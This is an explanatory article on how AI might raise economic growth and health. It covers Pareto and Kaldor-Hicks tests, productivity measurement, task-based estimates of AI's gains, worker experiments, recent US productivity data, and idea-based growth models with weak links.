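# How AI could raise economic growth and improve health, what the gains depend on, and how they affect the incentive to race

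## What positive-sum means, and how growth and health are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter, writing a program or reading a scan. Many economists and AI companies believe wider use of AI could make nearly everyone richer and healthier. Incomes would rise because the same number of people could produce more, and people would live longer because doctors and researchers would have better tools. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecasts much faster medical progress.

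The claim raises three questions. How would the gains arise? What do they depend on besides the technology itself? And does the prospect of them make rival developers more careful, or push them to race, giving up safety for speed to get the advantage of arriving first? The answers affect one another. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) argues that the tasks people must still do delay the large gains, while the harm may come sooner because damage to a single step can cause large losses. Weighing benefits against harms requires a common measure of how large a gain is and who gets it.

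### A larger total, and a gain for each person

A change is positive-sum when total gains exceed total losses, zero-sum when the two are equal, and negative-sum when the losses are larger. Suppose a shop owner pays a translator $8,000 a year, then switches to a free AI tool that does the job equally well. The owner gains $8,000 a year. Whether the change is positive-sum depends on what the translator does with the freed time.

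| What happens next | Shop owner | Translator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The translator finds other work paying $5,000 | +$8,000 | −$3,000 | +$5,000 (positive-sum) |
| The translator finds no other work | +$8,000 | −$8,000 | $0 (zero-sum) |
| The translator finds none, and spends $2,000 on retraining that leads nowhere | +$8,000 | −$10,000 | −$2,000 (negative-sum) |
| The translator finds the $5,000 job, and the owner hands over $4,000 | +$4,000 | +$1,000 | +$5,000 (positive-sum) |

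The top and bottom rows have the same total, but both people come out ahead only in the bottom row. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, because it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *Pareto's Revenge* (Kanbur, 2005) points out that almost every policy leaves someone worse off, so an economist who insisted on this standard could say almost nothing about real decisions.

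In the 1930s Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test. On Kaldor's version, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The top row of the table passes, since any payment between $3,000 and $8,000 would leave both people better off. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2019) use the example of a pie. Moving to a larger pie can always benefit everyone with the right transfers, but the move alone doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits.

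The problem with the looser test is that it requires only that the owner could compensate the translator. If the owner does pay, the change is a Pareto improvement and the looser test adds nothing. If the owner does not pay, the translator is still $3,000 short, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* calls the mere possibility of payment "a meager consolation". Some economists have credited Pareto with the idea of hypothetical compensation, but Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) found that he argued the opposite in his 1894 article, that compensation should count only when it is actually paid.

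Adding up dollars also hides a judgment about whose dollars matter. The test tends to favour the rich, who can offer more money for whatever they want. A common remedy, which Kanbur sets out, is to add up the logarithms of people's incomes, so that a small change counts as a share of the person's existing income. If the shop owner earns $80,000 and gains 10 percent, while the translator earns $20,000 and loses 15 percent, the sum of the dollars rises by $5,000 but the sum of the logarithms falls.

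Kanbur worries about more than the choice of weights. He imagines two equally poor people and a reform that gives one of them 100 and takes 30 from the other, a net gain of 70. At a cost of 10, the government could redesign the reform so that each gains 30. Kanbur prefers this version, even though the total gain falls to 60, partly because he does not accept that one poor person's gain cancels another's loss. His other reason is that people resist losses, which uses up resources and may stop a reform with a larger total gain from being adopted. A new technology that threatens many people's work could meet the same resistance, however large its total benefit.

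### Output per person and productivity

The usual measure of material living standards is output per person, which is gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) divided by the population. Because it is an average, it doesn't show how income is distributed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rise in national income shows a rise in welfare only under strict assumptions, above all that income is already distributed in the best way.

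Productivity measures compare output with the inputs used to produce it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs combined, including machines. In *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates this with companies that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day with shovels. Bob's two workers dig the same distance with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so Alice and Bob have the same total factor productivity. Carlos, with two workers and an identical excavator, digs a mile and a half a day. His total factor productivity is 50 percent higher, perhaps because he schedules the work or trains his crew better.

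What sets Carlos apart is total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. Nobody observes it directly. Statisticians work it out as a remainder, using a method that the economist Robert Solow introduced in 1957:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

Each share is that input's portion of total income. The remainder is the standard, though rough, measure of technical progress. The Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook page *Office of Productivity and Technology* says it also reflects, among other things, better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses.

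In *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6 percent in 2025 and combined inputs grew by 1.7 percent. Total factor productivity grew by the difference, which is 0.8 percent after rounding. Labour productivity rose by 2.2 percent, with 0.8 points coming from total factor productivity, 0.9 from workers having more capital to work with, and 0.4 from a more skilled and experienced workforce (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

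The distinction matters for AI because servers, data centres and software all count as capital. If a company buys AI servers and gets just enough extra output to cover their cost, its labour productivity rises but its total factor productivity doesn't, as in Bob's case. Only a rise in total factor productivity, like Carlos's, shows that the economy is getting more output from its inputs.

Higher labour productivity also doesn't guarantee higher output per person, which depends on how many hours people work as well. If output per hour rises by 10 percent while hours per person fall by 10 percent, output per person drops to 99 percent of its old level (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). People are more likely to welcome the extra free time if they chose it than if they lost their jobs.

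### A higher level or a faster rate

A technology can raise output once, or it can make output grow faster year after year. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a one-time gain. Productivity grew faster while light bulbs were spreading, but the extra growth faded once nearly everyone had them. Output per hour was permanently higher but grew no faster than before.

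Over a long enough period, the two effects differ greatly in size. Suppose an economy has an income per person of 100, growing at 2 percent a year. One invention raises income by 10 percent at once but doesn't change the growth rate. Another does nothing at first but permanently raises growth from 2 to 3 percent.

| | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invention | 122 | 164 | 269 |
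| One-time rise of 10 percent | 134 | 180 | 296 |
| Growth of 3 percent instead of 2 | 134 | 209 | 438 |

In the table, the two inventions produce the same income after ten years, but after fifty years income is far higher with the one that raises the growth rate. Ten years of good productivity figures could not, by themselves, show whether an invention had raised income once or raised the growth rate permanently, because real inventions take time to spread. If the 10 percent rise arrives evenly over a decade, measured growth in that decade is almost exactly 3 percent a year, just as it would be if the growth rate had risen permanently.

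Growth compounds, so differences in the growth rate that look modest lead to very different incomes over time. Income that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles after *t* years when (1 + *g*)^*t* = 2, so *t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). Income doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent growth (0.693 / 0.0198) and in a little over 7 years at 10 percent (0.693 / 0.0953).

US growth has historically been close to the slower figure. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article by Wynne and Derr for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, describes how US output per person has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. That steady pace multiplied income by about 18. At 10 percent a year, the same increase would take about 30 years instead of a century and a half.

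The 10 percent annual growth rate often used in discussions of AI is an assumption. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) adopts it to give AI the benefit of the doubt. According to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, growth at that rate would raise incomes more than 50-fold in 40 years, while US output per person has recently no more than doubled over the same length of time. The 50-fold figure assumes continuous compounding; with annual compounding, the increase is about 45-fold.

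### Years of life, and what they are worth

None of these measures counts a longer life as a gain in itself. The basic quantity for measuring longer life is the mortality rate, the share of people who die in a year. If the rate were the same at every age, life expectancy would be one divided by the rate. A constant rate of 1 percent would mean a life expectancy of 100 years, and halving the rate would double that to 200.

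A constant death rate simplifies models but describes actual lives poorly. At a constant 1 percent a year, half of all people would die by about age 69, and more than a third would live past 100. Real mortality is low in youth and climbs steeply in old age. Published life expectancies account for this by using the current death rate at each age to calculate how long a newborn would live, on average, if those rates never changed. They therefore rise as soon as death rates fall, well before anyone has lived the extra years.

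Length of life doesn't measure how well people live. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, combines the two by giving each year a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Ten years in a condition weighted 0.6 come to 6 QALYs. A treatment that raises the weight to 0.8 for those ten years adds 2 QALYs, the same as giving somebody two more years in full health. The weights usually come from surveys in which people compare states of health, and reasonable people disagree about them, particularly when rating disabilities they have never lived with.

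To compare health with income, economists look at how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values of about that size or higher when they write safety rules. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* uses such a value to conclude that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to one person.

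Jones converts this into a value for a single year, which he needs for his model of how much risk faster growth could justify. A typical 40-year-old American might live 40 more years, and $10 million divided by 40 is $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year. Dividing $250,000 by $40,000 gives 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6, so a year of life is worth about six years of average consumption.

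It may seem odd that anyone would value a year of life at more than they consume in it. The reason is that the first few thousand dollars of consumption, which pay for food and shelter, do far more for a person than the last few thousand. In Jones's notation the ratio is

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

where *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing from living a year with consumption *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the wellbeing from one more dollar. Dividing the former by the latter turns the value of the year into dollars, and dividing again by *c* turns the dollars into years of consumption. If every dollar did equal good, and life without consumption were worth no more than death, the ratio would be exactly 1. Because the last dollar does much less good than the first, it is higher. On Jones's usual assumptions it also rises as people grow richer, so that extra years gain in value relative to extra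 goods.

The figure of 6 is rough, because dividing by 40 treats a year at age 79 as worth the same as next year. It also describes an average American and would be lower for somebody much poorer. It still allows comparisons that would otherwise be guesswork. At these values, lowering a person's risk of dying this year by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $10,000, or a quarter of a year's consumption.

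A catastrophe here means an AI disaster that ends the payoffs of winners and losers alike. It would leave nobody to enjoy the higher incomes, and it would cut short the lives that better medicine had lengthened. The probability of a catastrophe therefore reduces the expected value of both the income and health gains, and no payment afterwards could make up the loss.

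## How AI raises output task by task, and what the data show so far

Most jobs involve many tasks, and AI speeds up only some of them. An accountant may use it to sort receipts and draft letters but still meet clients in person. To estimate AI's effect on a whole economy, economists often start from tasks. They ask how much of the economy's work AI can help with, how much of that work firms would find worth handing over, and how much firms would save.

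### From tasks to total factor productivity

Suppose translation makes up 2 percent of the cost of everything an economy produces, and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper. Total costs fall by 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 percent, and the freed resources can produce about 0.6 percent more. Output rises while inputs stay the same, so total factor productivity goes up. The gain is roughly the task's share of total costs times the percentage saved on it, a rule economists call Hulten's theorem. The rule works well for small savings, but large ones change how much of each task people buy, which changes the 2 percent share.

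For AI, the usual version of the formula has four parts:

gain in total factor productivity = exposed share × share worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of cost

The exposed share is the portion of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up. The next term removes tasks where AI would cost more than it saves. The last two terms give the overall saving, since AI reduces the labour costs of a task but not other costs, such as buildings and equipment.

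Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. He counted $19.90 of every $100 of GDP as coming from exposed tasks. Firms would find AI worth using for 23 percent of that, or $4.58. Labour accounted for 57 percent of the cost, or $2.61, and AI would save 27 percent of that labour cost, or 70 cents. He therefore estimated a gain of 0.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

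Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a result almost ten times as large.

| | Exposed share | Worth automating | Labour cost saved | Labour's share | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.199 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, main case | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 6.8% | 0.68 |
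| Aghion and Bunel, highest case | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 12.4% | 1.24 |

The largest part of the gap comes from Aghion and Bunel's higher figure for the share of work exposed to AI, which triples the estimate. Acemoglu took his figure from a study of the individual tasks in each job. Aghion and Bunel used a study of the abilities each job requires, which counts far more work as exposed. They also had to assume that a share of tasks is about the same as a share of GDP.

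Assuming a larger share of tasks is worth automating roughly doubles the estimate. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about half within ten years. This seems clearly better, because a ten-year forecast should account for the falling price of a technology that is quickly getting cheaper. The remaining difference between the estimates is in labour costs, and it depends mostly on whether to include an experiment in which programmers were 56 percent more productive at one narrow task.

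Aghion and Bunel also made a cruder estimate by comparing AI with past technologies. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched that of computers in the United States around 2000. Both this comparison and the formula describe a one-time gain and leave out AI's help in producing new ideas, which could raise growth for longer.

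Most later estimates are closer to Aghion and Bunel's than to Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected gains separately for 65 US industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services. An OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, put the figure at 0.25 to 0.6 points after allowing for how quickly firms are likely to adopt AI.

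Growth estimates can now also draw on records of how people use AI. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers examined 100,000 conversations with the company's model, Claude, and estimated that Claude cut the time for a typical task by about 80 percent. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog article that compares the approaches, gives a range of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year based on Anthropic's data. The 80 percent figure is uncertain because Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken without help, and the conversations don't show how long people later spent checking or correcting the work. The sample is also skewed toward tasks that people expect AI to do well.

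Even if the 80 percent figure were right, the estimate would still depend heavily on how much of the economy AI affects. The figure gives about 1.4 percentage points a year with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, but only 0.2 with Acemoglu's, because the saving then applies to just 4.6 percent of the economy.

More people are using AI at work, though many use it only lightly. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day.

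### Experiments with workers

The savings term in the formula comes from studies that compare people working with and without AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-service agents at a software firm. The firm gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during online chats, which made it possible to compare agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. Aghion and Bunel report that agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour in the first month and about 25 percent more after three months. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps because they followed suggestions that were worse than their own answers.

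Programmers show a similar pattern. In a 2026 paper, Kevin Cui and colleagues combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies randomly chose which of nearly 4,900 developers got access to an AI coding assistant. Those with access completed about 26 percent more tasks, and the less experienced developers again gained more. The estimate is imprecise, and the experiments used an early assistant that could do much less than current tools. Completed tasks are also only a rough measure of value, since a developer can complete more of them by making each one smaller.

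METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. They knew their projects very well, which left less room for AI to help, and they spent time reviewing and fixing what it wrote.

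METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first study now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less, again with a range that included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the gain because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The original slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools. The first study's finding that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them is still relevant to surveys that rely on such estimates.

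Gains also depend on the task. In testimony to the US Senate in June 2026, Rinehart (2026) warned that quality can stagnate or fall when people use AI for work it does poorly, or rely on it too much. The formula needs the average gain across all the work AI will affect, and we can learn little about the gain in plumbing, for example, from the average in customer service or programming.

### What the national figures show

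US productivity has grown faster since generative AI arrived. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. It had grown by 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2022, and by 3.3 percent from 1996 to 2004, when computers and the internet were spreading.

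The latest quarter looks stronger still. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised its first estimate of growth in output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent. Output per hour rose by about 1.2 percent in the quarter itself, and the annual rate is the growth that four such quarters in a row would produce. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) points out that the figures vary a lot from one quarter to the next. Over the full year, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, only slightly more than the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

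*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that very little of this growth comes from better technology. It relies partly on utilization-adjusted total factor productivity, a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. When demand is strong, a firm may run its machines for longer and ask more of its staff, so output rises faster than the recorded inputs even though the firm's technology hasn't improved. The adjustment is designed to remove this effect. In the year to early 2026, the adjusted measure grew by just 0.07 percent, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent.

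The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), updated in August, lowered the adjusted figure to below zero. The last column here averages the four quarters.

| Percent, annual rate | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.0 |
| Total factor productivity | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 | 1.1 |
| Utilization | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
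| Total factor productivity, adjusted | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 | −0.4 |

Statisticians have to estimate utilization because they can't observe it directly, and an adjusted series that goes from plus 2 to minus 2 within a year is very noisy, so its fall doesn't show that American technology got worse in 2026. The series gives little support to claims of an AI boom, but it can't rule out a gain of half a point a year. The August figures also stop before the strong third quarter.

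CSIS's second argument doesn't depend on utilization. CSIS finds that output growth has barely changed since 2013–2019, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. CSIS thinks many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let their workforces shrink. The industries that kept the most surplus labour cut back the most after 2022. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million Claude conversations, predicted which industries cut back or which became more productive.

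That is good evidence that AI was not the main cause of the early pickup, but it is weaker evidence about the present, because the industry data end in 2024, when far fewer people used AI at work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, though they still expect AI to have large effects later.

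Other evidence is more favourable to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows productivity in that sector, which includes software and publishing, growing much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* cites research that finds gains in occupations where AI use has spread, but concludes that a lasting rise in national productivity growth isn't yet clear. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, also finds a link between AI and higher productivity, but the link became less robust when BEA researchers changed their assumption about when AI had become widespread.

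In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas first wrote that gains on individual tasks were not yet visible in national statistics, then in March 2026 saw signs of them in the revised figures. But BLS (2026) explains that it raised its productivity estimates for 2024 and 2025 because it lowered its count of hours worked, with output unchanged. If that count is too low, productivity will look too high. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) suggests the count may be too low because the records used to correct US job counts leave out unauthorized immigrants, many of whom are still working.

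McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that UK output per hour rose by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter, as output rose by 2.0 percent and hours fell by 0.5 percent. The figure comes from a new method, which gives faster productivity growth than the old one because it counts fewer hours.

### Spending on data centres

Building data centres for AI also adds to GDP, whether or not the AI proves useful. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre in Ohio, including $60 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million, even if the servers then sit idle.

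National accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists must estimate this effect. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract the related net imports. They find a meaningful contribution to US growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026. The contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter because surges in imports offset much of the investment. Their total includes ordinary office computers and software, so it overstates AI's contribution.

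Extra GDP of this kind needn't raise productivity, because the builders and electricians who produce more also work more hours. It can still show up in productivity figures in two ways. Orders for data centres may keep factories busier, which raises output per hour while the orders last. The utilization adjustment should remove this sort of effect. Once the servers are running, they can raise only labour productivity, as the excavator did for Bob's trench diggers.

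If companies stopped building data centres, the extra demand from that spending would disappear almost at once. But an insurer that had learned to process claims in fewer hours of work with AI software would keep that gain as long as it could still run the software.

### What executives report

Executives can see what happens inside their own firms, but they may misjudge AI's effect, as METR's developers did. The largest survey, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms had adopted AI, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that released the paper. Yet *Firm Data on AI* found that nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.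 The first version of the paper, from February, gave the figure as over 80 percent of firms.

The same executives, most of whom had seen no effect from AI yet, expected it to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is a little under 0.5 percent a year, well above Acemoglu's estimate and within the range of the later ones.

A smaller American survey had more positive results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives. According to an appendix from the Richmond Fed, the executives credited AI investment with an average gain in labour productivity of 1.8 percent in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0 percent in 2026. The two surveys are hard to reconcile. If nine in ten firms had gained nothing, the rest would have needed gains of 18 percent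 to produce an average of 1.8 percent. The surveys covered different firms and periods, and part of the gap may come from the question, because executives who must name a percentage may give a small positive number where others would answer "no impact".

Neither survey points to a transformation. The median firm in the American survey planned to spend just $35,000 on AI in 2026.

### Why gains on tasks can be hard to see in national figures

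The simplest reason is that most work consists of tasks that AI hasn't sped up. If a programmer spends 30 percent of the week writing code and AI halves that time, it saves 15 percent of the week. Even that saving may not get more software to customers. If one person checks all the firm's new code, faster writing only makes the queue longer. Soto and colleagues cite such bottlenecks as one likely reason productivity trends have stayed fairly steady in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. A step that limits everything after it is called a weak link, and such steps matter even more for AI's long-run effect on growth.

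Firms also need time to reorganise, as they did with electricity. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, where one long central shaft drove every machine, so machines of the same type had to stand side by side. Large gains came only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the technology appeared, once small motors let each machine run by itself and managers could arrange the floor around the flow of work. Aghion and Bunel expect a similar delay for AI and suggest that it may be nearly over, since modern machine learning took off in the 1990s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would instead put the gains decades away, so the comparison explains why a delay is likely but is of little use for predicting when it will end.

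Some gains never enter the statistics. If a law firm uses AI to check contracts more thoroughly and charges the same fee, its clients get a better service but measured output stays the same. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so a fall in price can look like a fall in output unless they correct for it. They may also misattribute AI's contribution, because the firms that use it are spread across many industries.

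Reorganising has a further effect on the figures, which Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve in 2021. To use a new technology well, firms must first train staff, clean up their data and redesign how they work. This is investment, but national accounts leave most of it out. An insurer with 100 employees makes such an investment if ten of them spend a year redesigning the office around AI.

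| | Handling claims | Redesigning work | Claims a week | Claims per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| During the redesign | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 1,200 | 12 |

During the redesign, measured productivity falls by 10 percent, though nobody is working less or worse. The ten employees are producing something valuable that the statistics don't count. Afterwards, measured productivity rises by 33 percent from that low, which exaggerates the improvement because the firm handles only 20 percent more claims than it did at the start. Plotted over time, the fall and rise look roughly like the letter J.

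The J-curve could help explain why AI's effect looks small while firms are spending heavily on it. The weak adjusted figures for early 2026 would fit the curve's initial dip, but they would also fit noise, or spending on projects that won't work, because failed and successful redesigns both reduce output while they are under way. If the J-curve explanation is right, output per hour should grow faster over the next few years in the industries that adopted AI most heavily than in other industries, without another fall in hours or another surge in data-centre orders to account for the difference.

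## How AI could speed up growth itself, and what holds it back

An insurer that learns to process claims in fewer hours raises its output once. For the whole economy to grow faster year after year, AI would have to keep producing improvements at a rising rate. Whether it can depends mostly on how it affects research.

### Why growth rests on new ideas

An economy can't sustain growth for long just by adding machines. A crew of two trench diggers gains a lot from its first excavator and something from a second, but it has nobody to drive a third. But a better way of digging helps every crew that learns it, and each crew can use it without leaving less of it for the others. One discovery can therefore raise output per person in an economy of any size, and growth lasts as long as people keep making discoveries.

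Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe research with an equation that economists call the idea production function:

new ideas per year = *q* × *R*^λ × *Q*^φ

*R* is research effort, *Q* is the stock of ideas people already have, and *q* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) covers the effect of extra effort. If it is 1, twice the effort yields twice as many ideas, and it would be lower if researchers often duplicated each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) covers the effect of past discoveries. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the easy ideas have gone. Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1 and φ = −2, so ideas have become much harder to find. Dividing both sides by *Q* gives the growth rate:

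growth rate of ideas = *q* × *R* / *Q*³

If the stock of ideas doubles, research effort must rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate, so for small changes, research must grow three times as fast as ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's model, total output and research spending both initially grow at about 3 percent a year, which is enough for ideas to grow at 1 percent.

Suppose a country doubles its research effort at once and then lets it grow at 3 percent a year, as before. Growth in ideas jumps from 1 to 2 percent a year, then falls to 1.3 percent after 25 years and 1.1 percent after 50. Eventually ideas grow at the old rate again, and the country has 26 percent more of them than it would have had without the doubling (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). Even a very large one-time boost to research therefore produces a one-time gain, spread over decades.

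### When growth explodes and when it fades

Growth could keep rising only if research effort grew faster and faster. That is hard when people do the research, because the number of researchers depends on the population. AI that does research would loosen this limit. New ideas would lead to better and cheaper machines, which would do more research and find more ideas.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much new ideas raise research effort. Research effort has to grow three times as fast as ideas, so if 1 percent more ideas raises it by 4 percent, the next round adds 1.33 percent more ideas, which raises research effort even more. Growth then accelerates without limit, which economists call explosive growth. If 1 percent more ideas raises research effort by only 2 percent, the next round adds 0.67 percent and the one after that 0.44 percent, so each gain is smaller than the last. The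 dividing line is 3 percent, or (1 − φ)/λ percent for other values of the exponents.

Jones and Tonetti divide the strength of the feedback by this threshold and call the result Φ (capital phi). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1, growth in output per person settles at

Φ × *n* / (1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. With Φ at two thirds and a population growing by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by 2 percent a year. With a constant population, growth eventually stops.

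In an explosion, each doubling of income takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5 and so on, the equations give infinite income in year 40. No real economy can reach infinite income, so the equations must stop applying before then. The date is still a rough guide to when growth would become extraordinarily fast.

### The weak-link formula

The strength of the feedback depends on how much of the work machines can do. Suppose an engineering firm spends 50 hours on calculations and 50 hours on site visits for every bridge it designs. If AI does the calculations instantly, each design takes 50 hours instead of 100, and the same staff can finish twice as many. Even perfect software can't help the firm more than that, because somebody still has to visit the site. In general, if a share *s* of tasks, measured by cost, becomes *A* times more productive,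 output is multiplied by

1 / (*s*/*A* + 1 − *s*)

The formula assumes that every unit of output needs the tasks in fixed proportions. It also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones and do them as well as the people already there.

| Share of tasks AI improves | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
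| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI improves half of all tasks, making it another ten times better adds little to output. But if AI is good enough, extending it from 90 to 99 percent of tasks raises output from 10 to 100 times its old level. Most of the gain therefore comes when machines take over the last few tasks. The top row is Jones's own example, in which software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make Americans about 2 percent richer.

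Computing is the best historical evidence for weak links. Jones observes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Information technology still accounts for only a few percent of US income, because its price has fallen about as fast as its use has grown.

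Jones and Tonetti use a somewhat different formula for tasks that become infinitely productive:

output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0.5 the result is the same as in the last column of the table. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes the gains smaller. They estimate that automating all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, would raise output by a little under 20 percent. The bridge-design formula gives 50 percent for the same change. The estimates differ mainly because Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of work in all other tasks fixed, so no office worker retrains as a nurse or an electrician. Their figure is a reasonable estimate of the immediate effect, but it is too low for the long run if people change jobs.

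### What the Jones and Tonetti simulations show

In his 2026 essay, Jones takes seriously the possibility of both fast and slow growth. Machines that can do every human task might speed growth up a great deal. But the United States has been automating work for 150 years, and its growth rate has not risen. Jones suggests that inventions such as electricity and the semiconductor may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same.

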